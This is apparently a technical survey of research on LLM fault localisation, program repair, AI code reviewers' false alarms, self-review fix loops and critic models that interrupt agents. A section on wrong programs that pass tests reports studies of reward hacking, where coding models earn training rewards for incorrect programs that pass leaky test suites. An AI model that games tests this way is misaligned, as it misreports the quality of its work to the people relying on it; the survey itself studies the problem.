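Lines 3 and 4 tie for first place, although only line 4 is wrong. Testing more parcels wouldn't separate them, because every run that reaches line 3 goes on to line 4. If the method flags both, its localisation recall is 1 and its precision is 1/2.

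It narrows the search less for some other bugs. If the only mistake were `cost = 6` in line 1, all three tests would fail and lines 1, 2 and 5 would tie as the most suspicious, so the suspects would range from the first line to the last. If the suite contained only the 4 kg test, the original program would pass and there would be no failing run to analyse.

### Suspect lines against a fresh attempt

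A repair at the suspect lines can succeed because the location is right. It can also succeed because a small edit is easy to get right, or because any second attempt has some chance. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, separated these explanations by giving the same faulty programs three treatments:

- **Blind resampling:** the model writes a new program from the original problem, without seeing the failed one.
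- **Suspect lines:** the system cuts out the lines with the highest Ochiai score, and the model fills the gap between the code before and after it.
- **Random lines:** the system cuts out an equally long stretch of code elsewhere in the program, and the model fills that gap.

Each treatment had 16 attempts per program. The programs came from three open models with 26 to 32 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-26B). Each model wrote one solution to every exercise in three sets of Python problems, and 488 solutions in total failed the full tests.

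A repair system normally has only the visible tests that come with an exercise. These were enough to localise the bug in only 44 of the 488 programs (9.0%). Of the rest, the largest group, 212 programs, passed every visible test and failed only hidden ones. When Jha recomputed the scores with up to 80 additional tests per exercise, the number of localisable programs rose to 177 (36%). Most of the others now failed a test, but their top suspects covered more than 60% of the function, as they would after the mistake in line 1 of the delivery program. Jha excluded these programs because an edit of that size is too large to count as local.

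The table shows the results for the programs that the stronger suite made localisable.

| | Successful attempts | Programs repaired within 16 attempts | Attempts that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind resampling | 10.1% | 49 of 176 | 10.2% |
| Suspect lines | 4.4% | 12 of 177 | 48.9% |
| Random lines | 1.1% | 2 of 177 | 41.4% |

Blind resampling repaired 40 programs that editing the suspect lines did not, while editing the suspect lines repaired only 3 that resampling did not. The difference was clear for both Qwen models but not for Gemma, for which editing the suspect lines did slightly better on a sample of 34. Jha then tested a model from another company, Mistral-Small-24B, on 62 programs. It succeeded in 11.9% of blind attempts and 0.6% of attempts to edit the suspect lines.

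The evidence that the location itself mattered is weaker. When Jha pooled the three models, attempts at suspect lines succeeded about three percentage points more often than attempts at random lines (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 6.2), but the difference was not statistically clear in any single model. Jha calls this evidence suggestive. On the 44 programs where visible tests could localise the bug, 10.7% of attempts at the suspect lines succeeded, compared with 12.4% of blind attempts. With so few programs, that difference is too small to show which approach is better. The clear results therefore all come from tests that a deployed system wouldn't have.

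### Why the edits changed so little

In nearly half of the attempts to rewrite the suspect lines, the model reproduced exactly the text the system had removed. The same model had written the surrounding code, which made the same lines very likely again. Editing the suspect lines produced 0.23 different programs per attempt, compared with 0.83 for blind resampling.

The model's tendency to repeat the old text explains only part of the difference in success rates. Among attempts that did change the program, 8.5% succeeded when the model rewrote the suspect lines, compared with 11.3% under blind resampling. Jha also widened the rewritten span by two lines on each side, which raised its median length from one line to five. The model then repeated the old text in fewer than 5% of attempts, but blind resampling still did better.

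A local edit, which fills a gap in the program, took about 22 tokens on average, while writing a whole program took about 371. Sixteen local edits therefore used slightly fewer tokens than one new program, but they repaired only 6.8% of the programs, while a single new program had a 10.1% chance of success. Local edits are worthwhile only when there are too few tokens available to write even one new program.

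The experiment covers short, self-contained programs, mostly single functions, and models of 24 to 32 billion parameters that did not reason at length first. It also tests only one kind of repair, in which the model had to leave everything outside the gap unchanged and was not told the test results or that the removed lines were suspect. A model that knows which lines are suspect and can edit anything could do better.

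### What the error message adds

Showing a model its failed program can also keep it close to the old solution. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested three sizes of the Qwen2.5-Coder model, allowing each up to eight retries at every programming exercise it had failed. The paper compared fresh attempts with attempts in which the model saw its failed program and either a bare notice that it was wrong or the actual test output. The notice served as a placebo because it had the form of feedback but no useful content. The table gives the percentage of 378 exercises solved.

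| | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Fresh attempts | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and bare notice | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with a written diagnosis first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

For the smallest model, retrying with test output scored 12.2 points higher than not retrying, but 6.1 points lower than making fresh attempts. A study that compared test output only with no retry would therefore report a gain. Test output had no measurable benefit over the bare notice in any of the three models.

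Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% for fresh attempts. Showing them correct solutions to other exercises did no measurable harm, so the longer prompt alone doesn't explain the loss. The penalty for seeing the failed program was also smaller for better models. With the bare notice, it was 13.8 points for a model that solved 20% of the exercises at first and 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. A strong model's first attempt is presumably closer to a correct program and so a better starting point. These results therefore provide little evidence about the largest current models.

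İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested even smaller models, of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on harder cases. The study allowed four new attempts with each kind of prompt at 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. The models solved 26 cases when starting fresh and 8 when shown only the failed code. Adding facts from the test run to the failed code raised the total from 8 to 26, while adding the same number of generic bullet points raised it to only 11.

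İşcan's results suggest that real test facts can undo the harm done by showing the failed code, whereas Verma found no such benefit. İşcan's finding is fragile, because the advantage of real facts over generic text reversed in a small separate sample. In follow-ups, even a record of the program's execution did no better than a placebo. In both studies, feedback containing the failed program did not clearly beat the same number of fresh attempts.

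### Finding the right file in a repository

Real software projects may contain thousands of files, too many for a model to rewrite. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 reported issues from open-source Python projects. An agent receives the issue text and the project's code, and hidden tests check whether its change resolves the issue.

*Loc2Repair* (Al Awad and Ivanov, 2026) found that knowing the right file helped all three models it tested on this benchmark. Each model attempted the 500 issues with no hint, with files predicted by one of two small models, and with the true files, taken from the developers' fix. The three models could ignore the hints and edit any file. Overall, they resolved 44.7% of issues without a hint, 48.9% and 49.1% with predicted files, and 52.4% with the true files.

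Providing the true files turned 230 failures into successes and 114 successes into failures. Some of the 114 may be due to chance, since two runs of the same agent often differ. Even with the true files, nearly half of the attempts failed, so finding the file was only part of the problem. The experiment had no random-file control, but each condition allowed one repair attempt, so an extra attempt can't explain the gain.

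*SHERLOC* gives the repair agent a diagnosis as well as a location. A reasoning model searches the project for up to 20 turns without running any tests. For each suspect range of lines, it writes an explanation of the location, the root cause, an idea for the fix, related code and the likely effect on tests. On the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, it ranked a correct file first 84% of the time, but its line ranges covered only 39% of the code that needed changing, with a precision of 45%.

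The researchers gave these findings to two repair agents, each running on five different models. The share of issues resolved on SWE-bench Verified rose by an average of 4.4 points across the ten combinations. The paper's headline figure of 5.95 points uses the better of two versions in each case, and one of those versions relies on a judge that is given the true fix. When the agents received findings from a different, randomly chosen issue, the results stayed close to the baseline, so the content of the findings mattered.

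With one combination of agent and model, findings that the judge rated highly raised the success rate from 74.8% to 80.4%, while lower-rated ones reduced it from 38.5% to 31.3%. One of the five models, MiniMax-M2.5, lost four to five points overall. The model's familiarity with the projects may inflate SHERLOC's accuracy. Without access to the code, and with all file paths removed from the issue text, it still identified 58% of the correct files.

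### How precise the location needs to be

Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026) tested how exact a location has to be for a model to fix the bug, in *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*. They gave GPT-5-mini true locations in varying detail, using 61 combinations of files, functions and lines on the 500 issues. The model had one attempt and no tools, so it could read only the code in the prompt.

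| Code and locations supplied | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| No code | 3.6% |
| True files | 56.2% |
| True files, with the faulty lines marked | 56.4% |
| True files, with the faulty functions and lines marked | 59.8% |
| Additional relevant files and functions, with the faulty lines marked | 63.4% |

The jump from 3.6% to 56.2% mostly shows that a model can't repair code it hasn't read. Once it had the right files, marking the exact lines helped it resolve just one more issue. Adding other relevant files helped more, probably because they showed how the faulty code fitted into the project. *A Study on the Impact of Fault localization Granularity* (Townsend, Pravin and colleagues, 2026) found that naming the faulty function led to more repairs than naming the file or the line, though the best level of detail seemed to vary between tasks.

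Program size could therefore explain why these results differ from Jha's. In a short function, the model can already see all the code and can easily start over, so restricting the edit to one place mainly rules out other possible fixes. In a repository, the agent first has to choose what to read, and a file name can keep it from searching in the wrong place.

But the type of hint also changed. Jha kept all the code outside the gap unchanged, while the repository agents could ignore the suggested location. No study has varied program size and type of hint separately, so size is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation. The repository studies also did not compare hints with blind resampling using the same amount of compute.

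### When the agent can find the file itself

Location hints may also matter less as agents improve. *From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested six recent localisation methods with three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) in 18 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified and a set of 854 Java bugs. Adding the suggested locations lowered the success rate in 17 of the 18 comparisons, with changes ranging from −4.45 to +0.40 points. None of the losses was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the hints seem to have brought no benefit.

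Even without hints, the agents opened a file that needed changing in 89–99% of cases. Bugs that were easy to localise were often easy to repair too, so the hints tended to be best where agents needed them least. Wrong hints could also do harm. In 106 cases where a method called OrcaLoca listed no correct location, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 60.4% to 48.1%.

This is hard to reconcile with Loc2Repair, which used the same benchmark and a similar agent. The difference may be partly because the newer models were better at searching. They resolved between 58% and 79% of the SWE-bench issues without hints, compared with 37% to 53% for the models in Loc2Repair. SHERLOC also helped weaker models most. It raised one small model's success rate from 44.7% to 54.0%, while a much larger model's rate stayed at 63.0%, though it used fewer tokens on the search.

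Time limits may account for some of the rest. Al Awad and Ivanov counted a run as failed if it produced no valid fix within 30 minutes. True file hints shortened the average run by about two and a half minutes, which may have given some agents enough time to finish. Shi and colleagues also found that accurate locations reduced the tokens spent on repair by up to 39%, but current localisation methods often used more tokens than they saved.

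### From where to why

A location doesn't explain what went wrong there. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a function that returns the middle of three numbers. The line with the highest suspicion score returns y. A passing test also runs that line, but with x equal to y, so returning y is correct. The failing test runs it with y smaller than x. A list of suspect lines doesn't show this difference between the two tests.

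The tool FORECAST records which lines ran, the outcome of each condition, how values compare and which functions call each other. It then finds the conditions that best separate failing runs from passing ones and lists them in the order they occur. It doesn't use a language model for any of these steps. FORECAST adds the list to the end of the issue text, where any repair agent can read it.

Five agents attempted SWE-bench Lite with and without the diagnosis. Running on Claude Haiku 4.5, they resolved 70.9% of the issues with it and 48.5% without it. On the open model Qwen3.5, they resolved 56.1% and 31.2%. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers gave the agents only the locations from the diagnosis, and a diagnosis from another issue had no detectable effect. This is strong evidence that the explanation of the failure helped the agents more than the locations did. Shi and colleagues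 similarly found that a description of the cause improved repair beyond what the true locations achieved.

FORECAST has the same weakness as Jha's stronger test suite. It needs a test that reproduces the failure. In this experiment it used the benchmark's developer tests, which an agent facing a new bug report would rarely have. Access to those tests can't explain the whole gain, because the agent that gained most, RepairAgent, was already running them. The diagnosis also took a median of 40 minutes of computing time per issue.

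### Harmless changes to the code

Scores based on test runs don't depend on what the code looks like. Renaming a variable in the delivery program would leave every Ochiai score unchanged, and a line that never runs can't be flagged as suspicious. Language models that locate bugs by reading the code are much easier to mislead.

Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, planted simple faults in 1,307 Python and Java programs and asked ten models to name the faulty line. Whenever a model succeeded, they altered the program without changing what it does and asked again. The alterations included misleading comments, code that never runs, renamed variables and reordered functions. The models failed to find the same fault in 78% of these second tests.

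In one case, a program that places queens on a chessboard stopped checking one row too early, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the mistake. When given the same program with a function and a variable renamed and a misleading comment added, the model instead identified a harmless line elsewhere as the bug.

Among the changes applied in both languages, adding code that never runs reduced models' accuracy the most. Models found the fault 20% of the time after that change, compared with 29% after misleading variable names. The fault's position also mattered, with 56% of correctly located faults in the first quarter of the program and 6% in the last.

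The 78% probably overstates the effect of the changes. The second test included only faults that a model had located the first time, and a model that succeeded partly by luck may fail on a second try even if the program stays the same. The average also includes several small models that did much worse than the leading ones, and the newest model dates from 2025. Even so, the differences between kinds of change suggest that irrelevant text affects where a model locates the fault. A critic that has found a bug in tidy benchmark code may miss it in a project full of outdated comments and unused functions.

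### Wrong programs that pass

Tests can also fail to detect bugs. In Jha's study, the 212 faulty programs that passed every visible test made up 43% of all the failures. A loop that relies on those tests would have accepted each of these programs and stopped without trying to locate or repair the bug, so better localisation or repair could not have helped.

If a wrong program passes its tests, running them again won't reveal the bug. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied this problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, or about 105 each in an extended version. During training, a small model earned rewards for 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. An audit confirmed that about 48% of these programs were wrong (95% confidence interval 36% to 61%). Some of the other disagreements between the two sets of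 tests came from flaws in the tests.

Larger projects have the same problem. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 873 changes by coding agents, all of which passed their tests but differed in text from the true fix. When run alongside the true fix, 19.4% gave a different result in a situation that the issue described. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a different order of results. A language-model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, including one that loaded only 400 of the 589 modules it should have. A second model would have put the share somewhat higher, and no person checked the verdicts.

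Tests can also reject correct code, which affects the repository results above. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 (16%), had tests that rejected working solutions. In Loc2Repair, some of the agents that had the true files and still failed may therefore have written a correct fix.

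## False alarms in code review and automatic bug-fixing

Since wrong programs can pass their tests, many teams also have a language model review each code change before accepting it. The model can notice bugs that no test covers, but it also reports some problems that don't exist. A programmer or repair agent who acts on such a false alarm edits code that was already correct.

### CriticGPT and the inserted bugs

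OpenAI built CriticGPT, an early critic of this kind, to help the people who rated ChatGPT's answers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a GPT-4-family model that quotes passages from an answer and comments on each.

Training the critic required programs with known bugs, so OpenAI paid programmers to insert some into ChatGPT's answers. One answer contained a function that returned a list of n separate empty lists. A programmer changed it so that all n entries were the same list, and a change to one would appear in all of them. The programmers described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. OpenAI also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

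The programmers then rated several critiques of the altered program. They judged whether each critique mentioned the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, complained about trivial issues or invented problems. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques with high predicted ratings.

CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers from the same pool, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. The paper shows the main catch rates only in a chart, but it reports that critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time in hard cases. These were the tenth of cases where a classifier that McAleese and colleagues had trained to recognise altered programs was most confidently wrong.

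CriticGPT also invented problems and raised trivial complaints much more often than the human reviewers did, though less often than ChatGPT. In one example, a function was supposed to open files only inside the folder "/safedir", but it only checked that the path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly warned that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. It also exaggerated, warning that opening files in read-only mode could create vulnerabilities.

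These results don't give a false repair trigger rate, because every program in the two main tests contained a known bug. Another experiment comes closer to measuring one. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater looked at the answer and the critique together, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In the other 76%, the problem was minor or nonexistent.

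### Searching for longer critiques

A critique with more comments is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search procedure:

1. The critic has to quote a passage and comment on it. It does this four times, producing four partial critiques.
2. The reward model scores them, and the two best continue.
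3. Each of the two has to quote another passage, again in four versions. The process runs for four rounds and produces 28 critiques in total.
4. The system picks the critique with the highest value of

reward score + λ × number of quoted passages

A larger λ favours longer critiques. In an invented example, a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0 and one with five comments has 0.7. With λ = 0.05, the short critique wins by 1.10 to 0.95. With λ = 0.2, the long one wins by 1.7 to 1.4.

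The researchers tried four settings, which averaged two to five comments. Changing the setting let them balance coverage against invented problems without retraining the model, but they didn't know which balance would help raters most. People who worked with CriticGPT's comments did better than the model did at any of these settings. They often deleted comments, and their critiques contained fewer invented problems than those of a model alone with similar coverage.

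### Why OpenAI's later reviewer says less

By late 2025, OpenAI was automatically reviewing all of its own code changes with a model it had trained for the purpose. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for higher precision, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want each comment to be worth more than it costs:

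value of a comment = P × S − V − (1 − P) × F

Here P is the probability that the comment is right, S is the benefit of catching the bug, V is the effort of checking the comment, and F is the harm done by a false alarm. Suppose, with invented figures, that catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The comment is then worth making if P is above 37.5%. If catching the bug would save ten hours, 5% is enough. Pointing out a misspelt note to save someone five minutes isn't worthwhile even if the reviewer is certain, because checking the comment takes longer than that. The best precision therefore depends on the kind of bug the reviewer suspects.

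For a verifier that scores a model's code during training, Trębacz and colleagues instead prefer more false alarms and fewer missed errors, since false alarms there waste no programmer's time and missed errors do more harm. Users of other review tools have also asked for fewer false alarms. In March 2026, Gushchin's *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* announced a system that reviews every patch sent to several Linux kernel mailing lists. In *Re: Introduce Sashiko*, a kernel maintainer welcomed the system but wanted a lower false positive rate before it began emailing its reviews.

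OpenAI's code reviewer can read the whole project and run code. Trębacz and colleagues found that with this access, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% led to an edit, compared with 53% of the comments on changes by people.

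Programmers may ignore a correct comment about something unimportant, or follow an incorrect one, so the other 47% of comments can't all be counted as false alarms. The 36% isn't a false trigger rate either, because some of those changes did contain bugs.

### How developers respond to deployed reviewers

Independent studies differ widely on how useful deployed reviewers are. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,073 comments that developers had replied to, all written by CodeRabbit, a popular review tool. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments and accepted 36.4%, and the rest started a discussion. They rejected 35.8% of the comments about functional defects as invalid, a category that covers wrong, redundant and out-of-scope comments.

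The sample probably overrepresents bad comments, because people may be more likely to reply when they disagree. CodeRabbit had written 332,693 comments in the same projects, and more than 90% received no reply. The rejected comments make up about 5% of all its comments, but some of the comments without a reply were presumably wrong too. The acceptance rate had been rising when the data ended in September 2025.

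Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, counted 71% of 53,086 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex as useful, but their definition is generous. A comment counted if a person marked the discussion as resolved or wrote that they had dealt with the issue, and developers can also close a discussion to dismiss a bad comment. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) also distinguishes between closing a discussion, applying an edit and repairing the problem.

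Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 unresolved discussions. The most common explanations were that the suggestion was incorrect or that the design was intentional. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, similarly attributes some incorrect comments to a lack of unwritten project knowledge, which a reviewer can't get from the code.

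Another study, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026), measured noise by searching for keywords in the comments on 98 abandoned code changes that only automatic tools had reviewed. In 60% of the changes, at most 30% of the comments mentioned matters such as crashes, security or performance. This method would count a comment about a nonexistent crash as useful, and a correct comment that used none of the keywords as noise. None of these studies can give a false repair trigger rate, because nobody had established which changes were correct before the review.

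### Reviewing patches with known labels

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on 90 patches (proposed code changes) that coding agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Before the review, the researchers labelled 35 patches as correct and 55 as wrong with the help of stricter tests. Three Claude 5.5 models then reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. The models could read the issue and the project and run their own tests.

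| | Correct patches rejected (of 35): low effort | Medium | High | Wrong patches accepted (of 55): low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 37 | 26 | 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 36 | 33 | 27 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 43 | 35 | 28 |

Opus had a false trigger rate of 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 19% because there were so few patches. At higher effort, Opus caught more wrong patches without raising more false alarms, so the extra effort improved its judgement rather than just making it stricter.

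Even a 6% false-alarm rate matters when most patches are correct. Shen and colleagues estimate that about 17% of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. If 17 of every 100 patches are wrong, Opus at medium effort would reject about 9 of them along with 5 correct ones, so roughly a third of its rejections would be mistaken.

However, the labels are debatable. The researchers changed 11 of them after the reviews, and under the original labels Opus rejected 3 to 5 of 30 correct patches (10–17%). The stricter tests may also check for behaviour that the issues didn't require. A language model judged that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches, so some of the apparent misses may have been reasonable decisions.

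Most of the false alarms described real defects. Language models classified all 27 and found that 18 described a defect that the official fix also had, 5 described a defect outside the scope of the issue, and only one described a defect that didn't occur. No person checked this classification, but it is consistent with how the rejections were written, since nearly all included a reproduction, such as an input and the wrong output it gave. A loop that repairs such patches might improve the software, but it would also change code that nobody had asked it to change.

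### Fixing the same program again and again

Many automatic bug-fixers review their own repaired code and continue until they find no more bugs. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) studied what happens when such a loop has no tests to guide it. The study used 20 competitive programming problems, with 40 C++ programs for each. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, repeatedly looked for bugs in each program and fixed what they found, for up to 100 rounds. A program counted as correct if it passed all the hidden tests within the time limit.

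The models are small or old, and they saw only the current program, without the problem it was meant to solve, any test results or any record of earlier rounds. A person with only this information would also struggle to tell whether an unusual condition was a bug or part of the task.

The models either rewrote the whole file or made one edit at a time, replacing a few lines to fix the most important bug. The repair rate is the probability that an incorrect program becomes correct in a single round, and the damage rate is the probability that a correct one becomes incorrect.

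The table gives both rates as percentages for deterministic output (temperature 0). The last column was calculated for this report and doesn't come from the study.

| | Repair rate | Damage rate | Implied long-run share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, one edit, correct at the start | 6.2 | 29.3 | 17 |
| Gemini, one edit, incorrect at the start | 2.3 | 26.1 | 8 |
| Gemini, whole file, correct at the start | 4.0 | 16.5 | 20 |
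| Gemini, whole file, incorrect at the start | 10.1 | 7.3 | 58 |
| Qwen, one edit, correct at the start | 4.1 | 42.4 | 9 |
| Qwen, one edit, incorrect at the start | 0.4 | 44.0 | 1 |
| Qwen, whole file, correct at the start | 1.6 | 9.9 | 14 |
| Qwen, whole file, incorrect at the start | 1.9 | 6.3 | 23 |

Each row covers all the rounds for the programs in that group, so for programs that started correct, the repair rate measures how often a round undid damage the loop had done earlier. Gemini's single edits had a repair rate of 6.2% per round in this group, but only 2.3% in the group that started incorrect.

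The repair rate exceeded the damage rate only when Gemini rewrote whole files that were incorrect at the start. The difference of 2.8 percentage points is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Even at those rates, one round on 1,000 programs would fix about 10 of 100 incorrect programs and break about 66 of 900 correct ones.

With random sampling at temperature 0.7, most of the rates were lower. Gemini's single edits from correct code had a repair rate of 2.0% and a damage rate of 21.6%, while its whole-file rewrites had rates of 0.3% and 1.5%. The deterministic runs stopped as soon as a program repeated, but the sampled runs could include many later rounds in which nothing important changed, so the lower rates don't show that sampling makes bug-fixing safer.

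### What the rates would imply in the long run

To see where such a loop would lead, suppose that every program is simply correct or incorrect and that the two rates stay the same in every round. If p is the share of correct programs before a round, the share afterwards is

p × (1 − damage rate) + (1 − p) × repair rate

The share stops changing when as many programs become correct as become incorrect, which happens at

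long-run share correct = repair rate / (repair rate + damage rate)

For Gemini's single edits from correct code, the long-run share of correct programs is 0.062 / (0.062 + 0.293), or about 17%, whatever the starting share. If every program is correct at the start, 71% are correct after one round, 52% after two, 27% after five and 18% after ten. The 17% share is also the break-even point for a single round, so a batch with a higher share of correct programs gets worse.

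Real loops differ from this calculation mainly because they stop. If Gemini reports no bugs in a correct program, the loop ends and the program stays correct, whereas the calculation gives it a 29.3% risk of becoming incorrect in every further round. Programs also differ in how easily a model breaks or repairs them, and those that go through many rounds have more weight in the average rates. "Incorrect" also covers both a program with one misplaced symbol, which the loop may soon fix, and one built on the wrong method, which it may never fix. The 17% therefore shows how badly the two rates are balanced, but it doesn't predict the results of any particular system.

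### Endless cycles

Some deterministic runs never settled on a final program. In one example, Gemini removed the "+ 1" from a line that calculated the length of part of a text. In the next round, it reported a bug in the same line and put the "+ 1" back. The model had no record of the earlier round, so it would repeat these two edits forever. Its explanations also contradicted its edits, because it argued for the "+ 1" in the round that removed it and against it in the round that restored it.

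In some cycles, the program alternates between correct and incorrect versions. If a developer stops such a loop after a fixed number of rounds, whether the final program works depends on that number. A system that kept the earlier versions could detect the repetition, but it would need other evidence to tell which version is correct.

Single edits led to more and longer cycles than whole-file rewrites. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that rewriting everything at once helps the model keep the program's logic consistent, while a single edit often requires another to compensate. They also suspect that, for many programs, the model has learned only one correct version and treats other correct versions as faulty.

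A loop can also stop for reasons unrelated to correctness, so the program may still be faulty when the edits end. Sometimes the model reported a bug but replaced the code with an identical copy, or tried to replace lines that weren't in the program.

### A direction that controls willingness to edit

Wang-Lin and colleagues also looked for a signal inside Qwen that makes it edit code. They asked the model whether each program contained a bug and kept the cases in which it gave "yes" or "no" a probability above 90%. As with the critique vector for mathematical solutions, they took the difference between the average activations in the "yes" and "no" cases as a direction to add to or subtract from the model's activations.

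Subtracting the direction stopped all edits, so the correct programs stayed correct and the incorrect ones were not fixed. Adding it produced slightly more rounds of bug-fixing, but those runs often ended because Qwen tried to replace code that didn't exist. With the direction added, Qwen described a program that prints "Hello, World!" as both correct and containing a bug.

The researchers interpret the direction as an internal representation of buggy code. Two checks suggest that it represents more than Qwen's upcoming "yes" or "no". It was not very similar to the direction that produces those words, and changing it also changed how many issues Qwen counted in a different task. But the researchers had sorted the programs by Qwen's answers instead of test results, so the direction reflects the model's own classification of a program. Changing it makes Qwen more or less likely to report bugs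 in every program and doesn't help it distinguish real bugs from false alarms.

### Checking an edit before keeping it

The prompts in a bug-fixing loop may make false alarms more likely. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often rejected correct programs when asked to judge the code, explain their verdict and propose a fix. The same request can also reveal more real bugs, so a simpler prompt may miss some.

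The paper therefore suggests testing each proposed fix by running both the original program and the fixed version on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. The extra tests matter because many wrong programs pass the ordinary ones. If a loop keeps an edit only when the edited program passes a test that the original failed, it can't fix hidden bugs in a program that already passes every test. Qwen also left such bugs in place when the researchers reduced its tendency to edit.

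## Interrupting an agent in the middle of a task

An agent can waste an hour or send the wrong email before there is finished work to review. Some developers therefore run a critic alongside the agent and let it step in as soon as a run looks likely to fail. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues tested this at the company Writer in *The Intervention Paradox* (2026). Their critic predicted failures very accurately, but acting on its predictions lowered one model's success rate by about 26 percentage points.

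### A critic that forecasts failure

The critic was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model that Vasudev and colleagues fine-tuned to estimate the probability that a run will fail. They trained it on 7,636 steps from agents' attempts at two sets of questions and labeled each step with the final result of its run. A sound step was therefore labeled as a failure if its run later failed. The critic learned to forecast results but could not indicate which step was wrong.

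On tasks held back from training, the critic reached an AUROC of 0.94, so it gave a random step from a failed run a higher failure score than a random step from a successful run 94% of the time.

AUROC measures only how well a critic ranks runs, not what happens at a particular alarm threshold. Suppose a critic gives three failing runs scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and two successful runs scores of 0.80 and 0.70. Every failing run ranks above every successful one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But at a threshold of 0.6, which Vasudev and colleagues used, the alarm goes off in all five runs.

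They also tested a version with corrected probabilities. The correction, called temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of each prediction by a constant T:

log(q′ / (1 − q′)) = log(q / (1 − q)) / T

where q is the original probability and q′ the corrected one. The best T depended on which model the critic was watching. For GLM-4.7 it was 8.81, so the original probability had to exceed about 97% before the corrected one passed 60%. This cut the number of interruptions per task from 2.50 to 0.73. For MiniMax-M2.1, T was 1.05 and the number barely changed, from 2.78 to 2.71.

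### Undoing an action or adding a warning

When the predicted probability of failure passed the threshold, the system intervened in one of two ways. In one version, it undid the agent's last action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. In the other, it left the action in place but sent the agent a message warning that the action might lead to failure and asking it to reconsider. The system did not tell the agent what was wrong in either version. The agent could take up to 15 steps, and the system could interrupt it up to three times.

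The tests used 100 HotpotQA questions, 30 GAIA tasks and 202 household tasks in ALFWorld. The critic's training data included no ALFWorld runs. The table shows the average percentage of tasks that each agent completed.

| | No critic | Undo | Undo, corrected | Warn | Warn, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 | 49.7 |
| HotpotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
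| HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 | 36.7 |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 31.1 |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
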